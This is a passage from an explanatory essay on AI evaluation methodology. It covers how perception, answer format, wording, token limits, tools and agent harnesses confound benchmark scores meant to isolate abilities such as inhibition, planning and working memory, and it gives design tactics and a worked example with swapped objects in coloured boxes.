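The comparison with strings of X is the most informative because it removes only the readable word, while the list length, colours, instruction and answer format stay the same. The models coped with long lists of coloured X strings, so neither poor colour vision nor list length alone can explain the collapse, and something about readable words makes long lists hard.

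A model's failure to name the ink colour of a word need not be a failure of inhibition. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, two encoders that match images with captions, on images of a single word, so list length played no part. When the word and the ink colour didn't match, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time, but for the ink only about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2 scored 100% and 5–6%. When the letters were scrambled into a nonword, CLIP named the ink correctly in about 78% of cases.

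An encoder of this kind doesn't follow instructions, so it can't fail to keep a goal in mind. It represents words more strongly than colours. If a chatbot takes in images through a similar encoder, the colour may already be weakly represented before the model starts to answer, but only when a word competes with it. The strings of X can't rule this out, because they remove the competition in both perception and responding. However, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours in five-word lists, so enough colour information was evidently getting through. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found strong interference in text-only versions. Perception probably accounts for only part of the failure.

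The wording of the question also affects scores. Qwen2-VL, one of the chatbots Teker and colleagues tested, correctly named the ink colour of mismatched words 60% of the time when asked in a short sentence, but only 31% of the time when given a longer instruction to ignore the word. With other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Most people would need the same inhibition under any of these instructions, so much of the model's score must depend on how it interprets the question.

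Drift is another possible explanation. Once a model mistakenly reads a word instead of naming its colour, that answer may make it more likely to keep reading, as in the n-back study. This would explain why models do worse on longer lists and worst on mixed lists, where the correct answer for each matching word is the same as the word itself. Inserting correct colour names earlier in the answer, as Hu and Lewis did with letters, would test this.

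Patel and colleagues also argue that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, fail to increase control when conflict rises. People routinely do this, handling a mismatched word better just after another mismatched one. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested for the same effect in a sequence of Stroop trials. Of the 13 models, 12 showed it, and the last was probably too accurate to improve. This result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to adjust, although the adjustment may be too weak to protect performance on a 40-word list.

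According to TechRadar, most of the public criticism concerned the age of the models, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were long out of date when the paper appeared. The researchers had run a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 and found only slight improvements. However, GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing a program to read the colours.

Patel doesn't count this as success. In an interview for *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), he compares it to a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. He is right for a test of inhibition, because the program removes the conflict. He would also exclude written reasoning, which is more debatable, since reminding oneself of the rule is one way to follow it. Patel also says, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He says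 more training might get them through longer lists, but he would consider that a task-specific skill.

### Describing a puzzle before solving it

Wang and colleagues, who traced about 80% of failures on ARC-style puzzles to perception, also tried to separate perception from reasoning by experiment. Normally, a model sees all the pictures in a puzzle at once and gives an answer. In their two-stage version, a model first describes each picture in words. A model then receives only the descriptions and has to find the rule and apply it. The describing model sees each picture separately, so it can't compare examples and include the rule in its descriptions.

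Wang and colleagues compared the two set-ups on three collections of puzzles: small coloured grids, scenes in which some objects switch on a light, and line drawings that follow a hidden concept. They concluded from the differences that perception was the main reason for the models' poor results.

Describing a puzzle can still involve part of the reasoning needed to solve it. Someone who writes "a red square with a blue border" instead of listing the colour of every cell has already picked out the objects the rule is likely to be about. Describing the pictures separately doesn't prevent this. The two-stage version also gives the model more text to work with, which may help for reasons unrelated to vision. The error can also go in the other direction, because a description that leaves out a detail can make a solvable puzzle unsolvable.

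*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) makes the perceptual explanation more plausible. When objects overlapped, models lost much of their accuracy, whereas people mainly slowed down. Colour cues helped the models, apparently by making objects easier to tell apart, but did not make people significantly faster or more accurate.

The finding applies to puzzles that models receive as pictures. Developers often present ARC puzzles as rows of numbers instead, and a model that fails in that format can't have misread an image. But it may have trouble recognising a shape spread over several rows of digits. Recognising such shapes is another auxiliary demand and needs its own experiment.

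### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In these experiments, researchers can try to keep the ability being tested constant while they change one other demand. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models had to list every move, so harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles also required longer answers. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers interpreted this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

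A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a single wrong move makes the answer wrong. The table shows the chance of a list with no wrong moves at two levels of reliability, assuming about ten tokens (word fragments) per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99.9% per move | Perfect list at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
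| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | Practically 0 |

Accuracy can therefore collapse as towers get taller, even if the model's reliability on each move stays the same.

Alex Lawsen raised three objections of unequal strength in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. The limit was 64,000, so the objection holds for towers of about 13 disks or more, but not for towers of eight or ten, where models were already failing with most of their tokens unused.

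Another objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. The objection is correct, and those items don't measure reasoning. But the models also failed on some smaller, solvable versions.

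Finally, instead of asking models to list the moves, Lawsen asked for a short program that prints them, and the models succeeded with 15 disks. This removes the need for a long answer, but it probably also changes the ability being tested, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can produce from memory without planning.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. If working out a plan had been the main obstacle, supplying one should have helped. The models' difficulty evidently lay in executing a long procedure without making a mistake. This may be a serious weakness, but it is different from being unable to plan. The puzzle is not a pure test of planning in people either. In a 2000 study by Miyake and colleagues,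 inhibition was the factor that predicted students' scores.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The models still struggled at around eight disks, which suggests that output length was not the only problem. But they could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

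### When several demands matter at once

Changing one demand can show that it matters for a particular model. It can't show that no other demand is left, and the score on the improved version is easily mistaken for the target ability itself. Imagine a model that perceives half of all puzzles correctly, puts half of its answers in the required format and, given both, finds the rule 90% of the time:

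| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 22.5% |
| Perception made easy | 45% |
| Format made easy | 45% |
| Both made easy | 90% |

A researcher who fixes only perception will see the score double from 22.5% to 45%, and may conclude that the model reasons correctly 45% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Fixing either demand alone raises the score by 22.5 points, but fixing both raises it by 67.5, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

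A null result can also mislead. If the model never produced the required format, it would score zero with or without good perception, and perception would look irrelevant. Researchers can avoid this by varying demands in combination, as in the table. Two demands take four versions of the test, and ten would take 1,024, so researchers have to decide in advance which demands are worth checking.

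## Design tactics that keep the target ability dominant

Designers can make similar comparisons before they publish a benchmark, and use the results to give the target ability more influence on the score. The nine tactics below address different sources of impurity, and each can introduce a new source. They apply mainly to new items. Designers can instead select existing items by demand labels, as Zhou and colleagues do.

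Several of the examples come from *WMIP*, in which Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 language models could keep track of changing values without writing down intermediate results. In one item, Leo and Carol have 15 points each and James has 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then 3 more, which leaves him with 12. The 60 main items had three, five or seven such changes. The models had to reply with only the final number, in at most 16 tokens, and a reply earned credit only if it contained exactly one number, the correct one. On average, the models got 31.7% of the items right.

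### Lower the auxiliary demands

Plain wording, a short answer and a familiar layout leave a model fewer ways to fail for reasons unrelated to the target ability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of a separate set of 30 items right in their original wording, because every reply ran into the token limit. When Hou and colleagues phrased the same items more casually, with the same limit and scoring, it got 27 right. In seven of the 30, no change affected the person in question, so the model could have copied the starting value. But at least 20 of its correct answers were on the 23 items that involved some updating, which shows that the model could do the task and that the original wording had hidden this.

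Scoring can also add a demand. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that different rules for extracting an answer can give identical text different scores. Hou and colleagues found this when they raised the token limit to 512 and kept the prompt for the main items unchanged. Of the 1,080 replies, 342 were scored correct when a reply had to contain exactly one number, and 550 were scored correct when the last number in the reply counted as the answer.

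The second rule also shows how this tactic can go too far. Under that rule, Sonnet 4.5's score on the main items rose from 0 to 60 out of 60. But all 60 replies contained several numbers, so the model was probably writing out intermediate values, which the test was supposed to prevent. Sonnet 4.5 and three other models that had mostly run out of tokens before account for 191 of the 195 correct answers that the higher limit added. For these models, the easier format may have removed part of the need for the target ability along with the auxiliary demand.

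### Supply what is not being tested

A designer can provide any plan or facts that a task requires but that the designer doesn't want to test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) to find out how reliably models carry out a long procedure. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to plan and no facts to recall.

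All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These mistakes can't come from poor planning. Reasoning models did far better. In a version that gave many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

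Supplying a dictionary can add a new demand, because the model has to find the right entry. Sinha and colleagues therefore tested lookup and addition separately, and found that models were much more accurate at either one alone than at the two combined. Supplying a plan works only if the task has one correct procedure. In more realistic tasks, a model may depart from the plan and still be right.

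### Remove useful prior knowledge

A model may answer a reasoning question from memory. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using two collections of more than 6,000 linked documents with the same structure. One describes real people and places, and the other gives them invented names. For example, the real-world answer to "Who is Ryan Reynolds's birthplace named after?" is George Vancouver. In the invented world, the actor is Derek Veylan, his birthplace is Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

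Without any documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one. The difference measures how much memory alone contributes. When models received ten documents that included all the necessary facts, they did about as well in the invented world as in the real one, and sometimes better, so the new names had not made the reasoning harder.

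Gu and colleagues point out that a low score in an invented world is ambiguous unless the model is also tested on the real-world version. The reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on.

Invented material can also introduce a new demand. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) discusses puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n, because the last letter moves one place along the shuffled alphabet. Nobody can solve this from memory of the ordinary alphabet, but solving it requires counting to find positions in an unfamiliar list. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on rules like those of an invented language, avoids this problem by leaving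 out rules that depend on counting.

### Score the parts separately

Maths word problems require a solver to work out which calculation to do and then to do it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested the two skills with four versions of each problem:

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
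| Set-up with numbers | The same | 12 × (50/60) |
| Set-up with symbols | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |
| Arithmetic | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |

When models had to answer immediately, they made more mistakes in the arithmetic than in the set-up. Letting them write out their steps raised accuracy across four models by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the full problems and 58.7 on the arithmetic, but only 6.7 on the symbolic set-up. A low score without written steps is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. The models still made many set-up errors, though. In the symbolic version, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 45.7% right and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got 76.8%.

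Each part can have its own auxiliary demands. The symbolic version requires algebraic notation, and because a correct expression can take many forms, Cheng and colleagues needed another language model to mark the answers. Its marks matched those of human markers on 94% of a sample.

A model may also solve the whole problem without using the parts. To check this, Cheng and colleagues recorded Llama-3 8B's internal activity on a subtraction problem with symbols, then copied it into the middle layers while the model was working on 5 + 3. The answer shifted from 8 towards 2, which suggests that the model chooses an operation first and then applies it to the numbers. The evidence comes from problems with one or two operations, whereas real benchmark problems can take eight steps.

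### Add a matched control condition

A control task keeps the auxiliary demands and removes or lowers the target demand. Hou and colleagues wrote lists of point changes for twelve people and asked for the final scores of one, two or four of them. In the control lists, they assigned those people's changes to others, so the correct answers were the starting scores. The length of the list and the sizes of the changes stayed the same.

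| People asked about | With tracking | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28.6% | 37.8% | 9.2 points |
| Two | 25.3% | 49.7% | 24.4 points |
| Four | 23.3% | 51.7% | 28.3 points |

Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 control items right but only 4 of 60 when the items required tracking, so it could read the lists and report scores but could not keep them up to date. GPT-5.2 got every item right in both conditions, so the comparison does not show where its limits are.

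The low control scores are a problem. Many replies ran out of tokens, but some models also gave wrong answers in the correct format. When nine of them had to report one person's score, 86 of their 95 properly formatted control answers were wrong, even though no change had affected that person. The control still required them to ignore other people's points, which is arguably part of tracking. A control that requires some of the target ability makes the gap between control and test scores too small.

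Comparisons are also more reliable when every condition uses the same items. *DoubtBench* (2026), which measures how different prompts affect models, uses every item under every prompt, so no condition can end up with easier questions. Another control is to remove something the task is supposed to need. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, checked each candidate question without its image to filter out those a model could answer from the text alone.

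### Gate on prerequisites

A gate checks beforehand that a model can meet a task's auxiliary demands, like the practice session Hu and Lewis used for the n-back task. Lucky guesses were rare because the model had to name the earlier letter. If it had only needed to answer yes or no, a model guessing at random would have had an 86% chance of correctly completing the required two sequences in a row within ten attempts.

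Gates can apply to single items as well as whole models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes an item-level gate for consistency tests. An item counts only if the model answers the original multiple-choice question correctly, so missing knowledge isn't mistaken for inconsistency.

*KWBench* (2026) uses a gate to separate recognising a problem from handling it. It tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work without a hint, and gives a response marks for quality only if it passes that test. On the tasks they passed, the top eight models scored between 76.6% and 84.1%, so they differed little in how well they handled a problem once they had recognised it.

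Such averages can mislead, because each model passes a different set of tasks, and a weak model may pass only the easy ones. *KWBench* therefore also compares Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the 26 tasks that both passed, where they scored 0.816 and 0.819. Designers should also report how many items or models a gate excludes, since a score based on the few that remain is weak evidence about the rest.

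### Raise difficulty along the target demand only

If a score falls as the demand on the target ability rises and everything else stays constant, that ability is the likely cause. Hou and colleagues increased the number of changes in their lists from 3 to 100, and average accuracy fell from 44.4% to 0.8%. With 50 changes or more, no model got more than 2 of 20 items right.

However, longer lists also take longer to read and contain more irrelevant changes. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes memory tests that only lengthen a sentence, because the extra length may add processing without requiring the model to store something at the same time, whereas human working memory has to do both.

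Another of Hou and colleagues' tests holds the length constant. Each list has nine lines, and three of them change one person's score. The models had to give that person's score after the first, second or third change, and accuracy fell from 53.3% to 36.4% and then 30.0%. The lists were identical, so their length can't explain the decline. But this test also requires the models to find a particular point in the list. When they had to give the second score, 47 of the wrong answers were the first score and 19 were the final one.

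### Vary the formats

Factor analysis and simple averaging remove an auxiliary demand only if the tasks don't share it. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) tried to isolate the part of a model's internal activity that supports logic. Most of its tasks used the answers "1" and "2", so it might have isolated the handling of those labels instead. The models were therefore also tested on the same general-knowledge questions with "1"/"2" and "A"/"B" labels, and on multiplication problems with no labels. Before any intervention, accuracy with the two kinds of label differed by at most 0.6 points, so the labels were about equally easy.

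Wording mattered much more in the study by Hou and colleagues, where rewording the items changed the ranking of 18 models more than replacing them did. When they phrased the same 30 items in five ways, the rankings correlated at 0.67 on average. Rankings from four sets of different items in a single wording correlated at 0.82, even though each set had only 15 items.

Averaging over formats doesn't remove a demand that they all share. All five wordings required a single number within 16 tokens. An average may also not reflect performance in any single format. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47% across the five wordings, but scored 0% in one and 90% in another. Finally, a new wording may change the task itself, so *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* required its team to agree that all three versions of each rule meant the same thing.

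### Fix tool access

A calculator, a program or written notes can take over part of a task, so designers should decide in advance what a model may use. Webb and colleagues thought GPT-4 had failed the shuffled-alphabet puzzles because it counted badly. When they let it write and run code, its accuracy rose to about the level of the human participants. It used the code only to find the positions of letters and worked out the analogies itself.

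The two conditions differed in more than access to code. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually explained its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning. The researchers also used different randomness settings and, with code, repeated the question whenever the model declined to answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends holding the model and data fixed and changing one main condition at a time.

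The tools a test should allow also depend on the ability it targets. Code is a reasonable aid in a test of analogies, but a few lines of code would solve every item in Hou and colleagues' tracking test.

### A worked example: testing working memory

Suppose a designer wants to measure how well a language model tracks changing locations without taking notes. The first draft of the test is a 600-word story in which museum staff move twelve famous paintings between rooms. The model has to report in JSON how many Impressionist works each room contains at closing time.

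A model could fail because it loses track of the paintings. It could also misread the story, not know which painters were Impressionists, miscount, or leave out a bracket. And it could succeed by writing a program. The designer can deal with these problems one at a time:

1. **Fix tool access.** The model may not run code or reason in writing before it answers.
2. **Supply what is not being tested.** A label after each title gives the painting's style.
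3. **Remove useful prior knowledge.** The model may still know where the paintings really hang, so everyday objects in coloured boxes replace them. The labels are then unnecessary.
4. **Lower the auxiliary demands.** Short numbered sentences replace the story, and the answer is a single colour.
5. **Score the parts separately.** Counting gets its own set of questions.

The second draft contains sentences such as "Move the key to the blue box" and ends with "Where is the key?" The model only has to find the last sentence that mentions the key, though this draft looks much purer. Hou and colleagues' models got 90% right on comparable items, where each sentence directly assigned a new colour, location or status.

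The designer therefore replaces the moves with swaps. To know whether a swap affects the key, the model has to know where the key is at that point, so it must store a location and process new information together. A short version of the final item starts with the key in the red box, the coin in blue, the ring in green, the stamp in white, the bell in black and the cork in yellow. The instructions are:

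1. Swap the contents of the red and blue boxes.
2. Swap the contents of the red and yellow boxes.
3. Swap the contents of the blue and green boxes.
4. Swap the contents of the green and white boxes.

The same list provides questions at four levels:

| Object in the question | Times it moves | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0 | Black |
| Ring | 1 | Blue |
| Coin | 2 | Yellow |
| Key | 3 | White |

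Asking about a different object raises only the demand on the target ability, because the list stays the same. The question about the bell is the matched control, since the model has to read the same sentences and answer in the same way but has no moves to follow. A full test would use longer lists in random order and vary which objects and boxes fill each role.

Before the main test, the model has to answer at least 18 of 20 questions about lists with a single swap. Passing this gate shows that it knows what a swap is. If it fails, the designer reports that the test could not measure its tracking, instead of giving it a zero. The designer also varies the format, with a second version in which people change seats and the answer is a seat number, and a third in which players trade cards and the answer is a name.

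One impurity is harder to remove because the whole list stays in the model's input. When the model reaches the question, it could retrace the key's path instead of having updated the location as it read. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their test. The final version measures tracking without notes, which is not quite working memory in the human sense.

### Subtraction and division

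Suppose a model gives the right location for 60% of the objects that move three times and 80% of those that never move. The designer can subtract the scores to get a gap of 20 percentage points, or divide them to get a success rate of 60/80 = 75% for the target step.

The answers differ because the calculations use different totals. Out of 100 lists, the model fails about 20 for reasons unrelated to movement, such as misreading a sentence. Of the other 80, it gets 60 right and loses track of the object in 20. Those 20 tracking failures are 20% of all the lists, but 25% of the 80 on which the model reached the target step.

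The choice between subtraction and division matters when designers compare models. A second model that scores 30% on the full task and 40% on the control has a gap of only 10 points, which makes its tracking look better than the first model's. Division gives 75% for both. The second model tracks as well as the first, but it fails more often before tracking begins, so it has fewer chances to lose an object. Division is the better choice when a task needs every step to succeed, as Cheng and colleagues assume for word problems. Subtraction suits tasks in which the target demand lowers every model's score by a similar number of points, whatever its control score.

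Dividing the scores is valid only if the auxiliary steps are equally hard in both conditions. If following the moves also made the sentences harder to read, so that the model completed the auxiliary steps on only 70% of the full items, the target rate would be 60/70, or 86%.

The 75% figure describes the model's tracking in general only if the steps are also independent, because it covers only the 80 lists on which the auxiliary steps succeeded. On the other 20, the model might have tracked every object correctly or none of them, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Sinha and colleagues found that steps in a long task can depend on one another. When they planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, although Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not.

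Scores also need to be corrected for lucky guesses. With six boxes, a random guess is right about 17% of the time. If the model guesses whenever it can't solve an item, scores of 60% and 80% mean that it solved 52% and 76% of the items without guessing. Dividing 52% by 76% gives 68%.

Hu and Frank mostly used a third measure, the difference in log odds. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% gives odds of 4 and 60% gives 1.5, a ratio of about 2.7. A fall from 95% to 88% gives nearly the same ratio. The measure helps compare scores near the top of the scale, where they have little room to differ, but it doesn't provide a success rate for the target step.

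Differences between two scores are noisy for models as well as people. With 100 separate items in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 8 to 32 points, and with 1,000 it narrows to about 16 to 24.

### The cost of purer tasks

Each change to the museum story made the test less like anything a user would ask a model to do. An assistant in an office has to read long documents, use background knowledge and produce output in a particular format, and it can usually take notes. The coloured-box version leaves all of this out and covers only one kind of working memory.

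A purer test may be no better at predicting practical performance. Hou and colleagues compared their results with a public leaderboard of how well models use software tools. Scores on the tracking test correlated with the leaderboard at 0.45, compared with 0.72 for simple one-step arithmetic. With only 18 models, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that isolating the ability improved the prediction.

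Removing prior knowledge has a similar drawback. When GPT-5-mini navigated between pages about the real world and could see only their links, 48% of its steps mentioned people or places it had not yet encountered on those pages. A test set in an invented world prevents a model from using such prior knowledge, although most users would want it to.

Isolated tests can still reveal weaknesses that matter elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their running-total task "necessary, but not sufficient" for long real-world tasks. But they found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely both on that task and in more realistic tests, including simulated shopping and household chores.

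A benchmark's name should reflect how narrow it is. Melanie Mitchell argues in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024) that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability does not mean beating them at that ability. "Tracking swapped objects without notes" would be a more accurate name for the final test than "working memory". A museum that wanted an assistant to maintain its inventory would probably learn more from the first draft, but if the assistant failed, the coloured boxes would be more useful for explaining why.

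## Benchmarks built to isolate abilities

Some designers choose an ability first and then build tasks to test it. They write items that require no specialised knowledge, borrow tests from clinical psychology, or choose questions that almost anyone can answer. The scores show some of the auxiliary demands that remain.

### Keeping knowledge out of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. He objected to judging intelligence by success at particular tasks, because a system can also succeed through knowledge and practice. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule and requires only basic knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

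This removes the need for specialised knowledge but leaves other demands, including perception. Wang and colleagues found that perception was usually the first obstacle when models received the puzzles as pictures.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and the puzzles are passive because the solver has all the information from the start. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour codes and the legal actions, but no list of objects, rules or goals. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level in no more actions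 than people playing for the first time.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games target: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it. The games are good at excluding prior knowledge, but a single score covers all four abilities, which depend on one another. An agent that never tries the right button can't learn what that button does, so poor exploration can look like poor modelling.

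### One model, two harnesses

A game takes many turns, and the harness, the software around the model, determines what the model retains between them. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's own reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both:

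| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

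Someone playing one of these games remembers what each button did and why they pressed it. On the standard harness, the model has only its own notes. If the notes don't record what a button does and the model has to try it again, it loses points even if it eventually wins, because the score depends on the number of actions. The 30-point gap is roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra loses by relying on its notes. More reasoning seems to make up for some of this loss, since GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort. With the adapter, the scores were too close to 100% to show whether extra effort helps.

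Memory isn't one of the four abilities that ARC Prize lists. By that definition, note-taking is an auxiliary demand, and the adapter score better reflects the target abilities. A researcher who counts choosing what to remember as part of modelling would have reason to prefer the standard score. The standard harness is also better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the adapter score, 99.9%. If a reader compares that figure with a rival's standard score, part of the difference will come from the harness rather than the models.

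The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. But Zeng and colleagues give Sol's earlier scores as 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, so tripling them would yield at most about 40%. With much the same help, Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, where Sol had done worse. The newer model must account for a large part of that difference.

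A harness can also do part of the work a benchmark is meant to test. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with unchanged weights. The researchers used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which probably raised the score a little. The provider adapter lets a model keep its own work, whereas Schema supplies a method for modelling the game, so Sol's 95% is weaker evidence that it would have found such a method unaided.

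Contest entries raise the same problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open model. Its agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that persist when the model's input fills up. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices, so the score doesn't measure the language model's reasoning alone.

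The agents' notes are more informative about modelling than the total score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the rules and state of each game. In one game, the model recorded the direction of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms around it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes this as evidence of symbolic world models, but says the main unknown is how robust the ability is. Results from these games can't show that, because the games are all small, have exact rules and present all information through a grid.

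### Ten faculties and their overlaps

If a system's score depends on its harness, a test has to specify which parts of the system count. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues expect that separating a model from the rest of the system will become impractical, and results for the model alone would not describe what people use.

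Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that giving a system tools can spoil a test. For example, questions about historical events no longer measure a system's memory if it can search the web. They say that human participants should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the questions still don't measure memory, because the participants can search the web too. To measure memory, a designer has to switch search off for both the system and the participants.

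The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are meant as building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions. Tasks for the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are meant to combine several building blocks.

The building blocks overlap as well. In their framework, Burnell and colleagues list selective attention under attention but note that researchers often consider it an executive function. Learning and memory are also hard to test separately, because a system can't remember new information that it never learned. Burnell and colleagues attribute a failure to learning if the system recalls old facts but can't update them, and to memory if it learns something and later loses it. A designer could apply this distinction by testing a system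 right after it studies the material and again after a delay.

Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to vary in format and difficulty, as well as isolate each faculty. They also want scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's profile would show what percentage of those people it outperforms on each faculty.

Many of the necessary tests did not exist, so Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June.

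### When one ability compensates for another

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which grew out of a century of factor analyses of mental tests. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they give ten domains 10% each:

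| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

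Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a system may pass a broad test through "compensatory strategies", using a strong ability to get around a weak one. To address this, they test many narrow abilities separately, with tasks adapted from those psychologists use with people.

The ten domains have equal weights, so each can add at most 10% to the total, which limits how much strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. A brilliant mathematician and an excellent one both get 10% for mathematics, so the brilliant one's extra ability can't make up for poor memory. Below the cap, points from one domain can still make up for points lost in another. A system with full marks in nine domains but no long-term memory storage, which could not retain anything from one day to the next, would score 90%, the same as a system at 90% of the human standard in all ten. Multiplying the domain scores instead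 of adding them would give both the system without memory storage and GPT-5 a score of zero.

Dividing a benchmark into separate domains doesn't guarantee that it measures separate abilities, either. Eight of the ten points for working memory require the system to process images, sound or more than one kind of input. GPT-4 could process neither images nor audio, so it could earn only the two points for text, and it earned both. Its score of 2% therefore mostly reflects the inputs it couldn't process rather than a severe memory deficit. GPT-5 also earned both points for text, so its whole improvement in working memory came from the visual and cross-modal parts.

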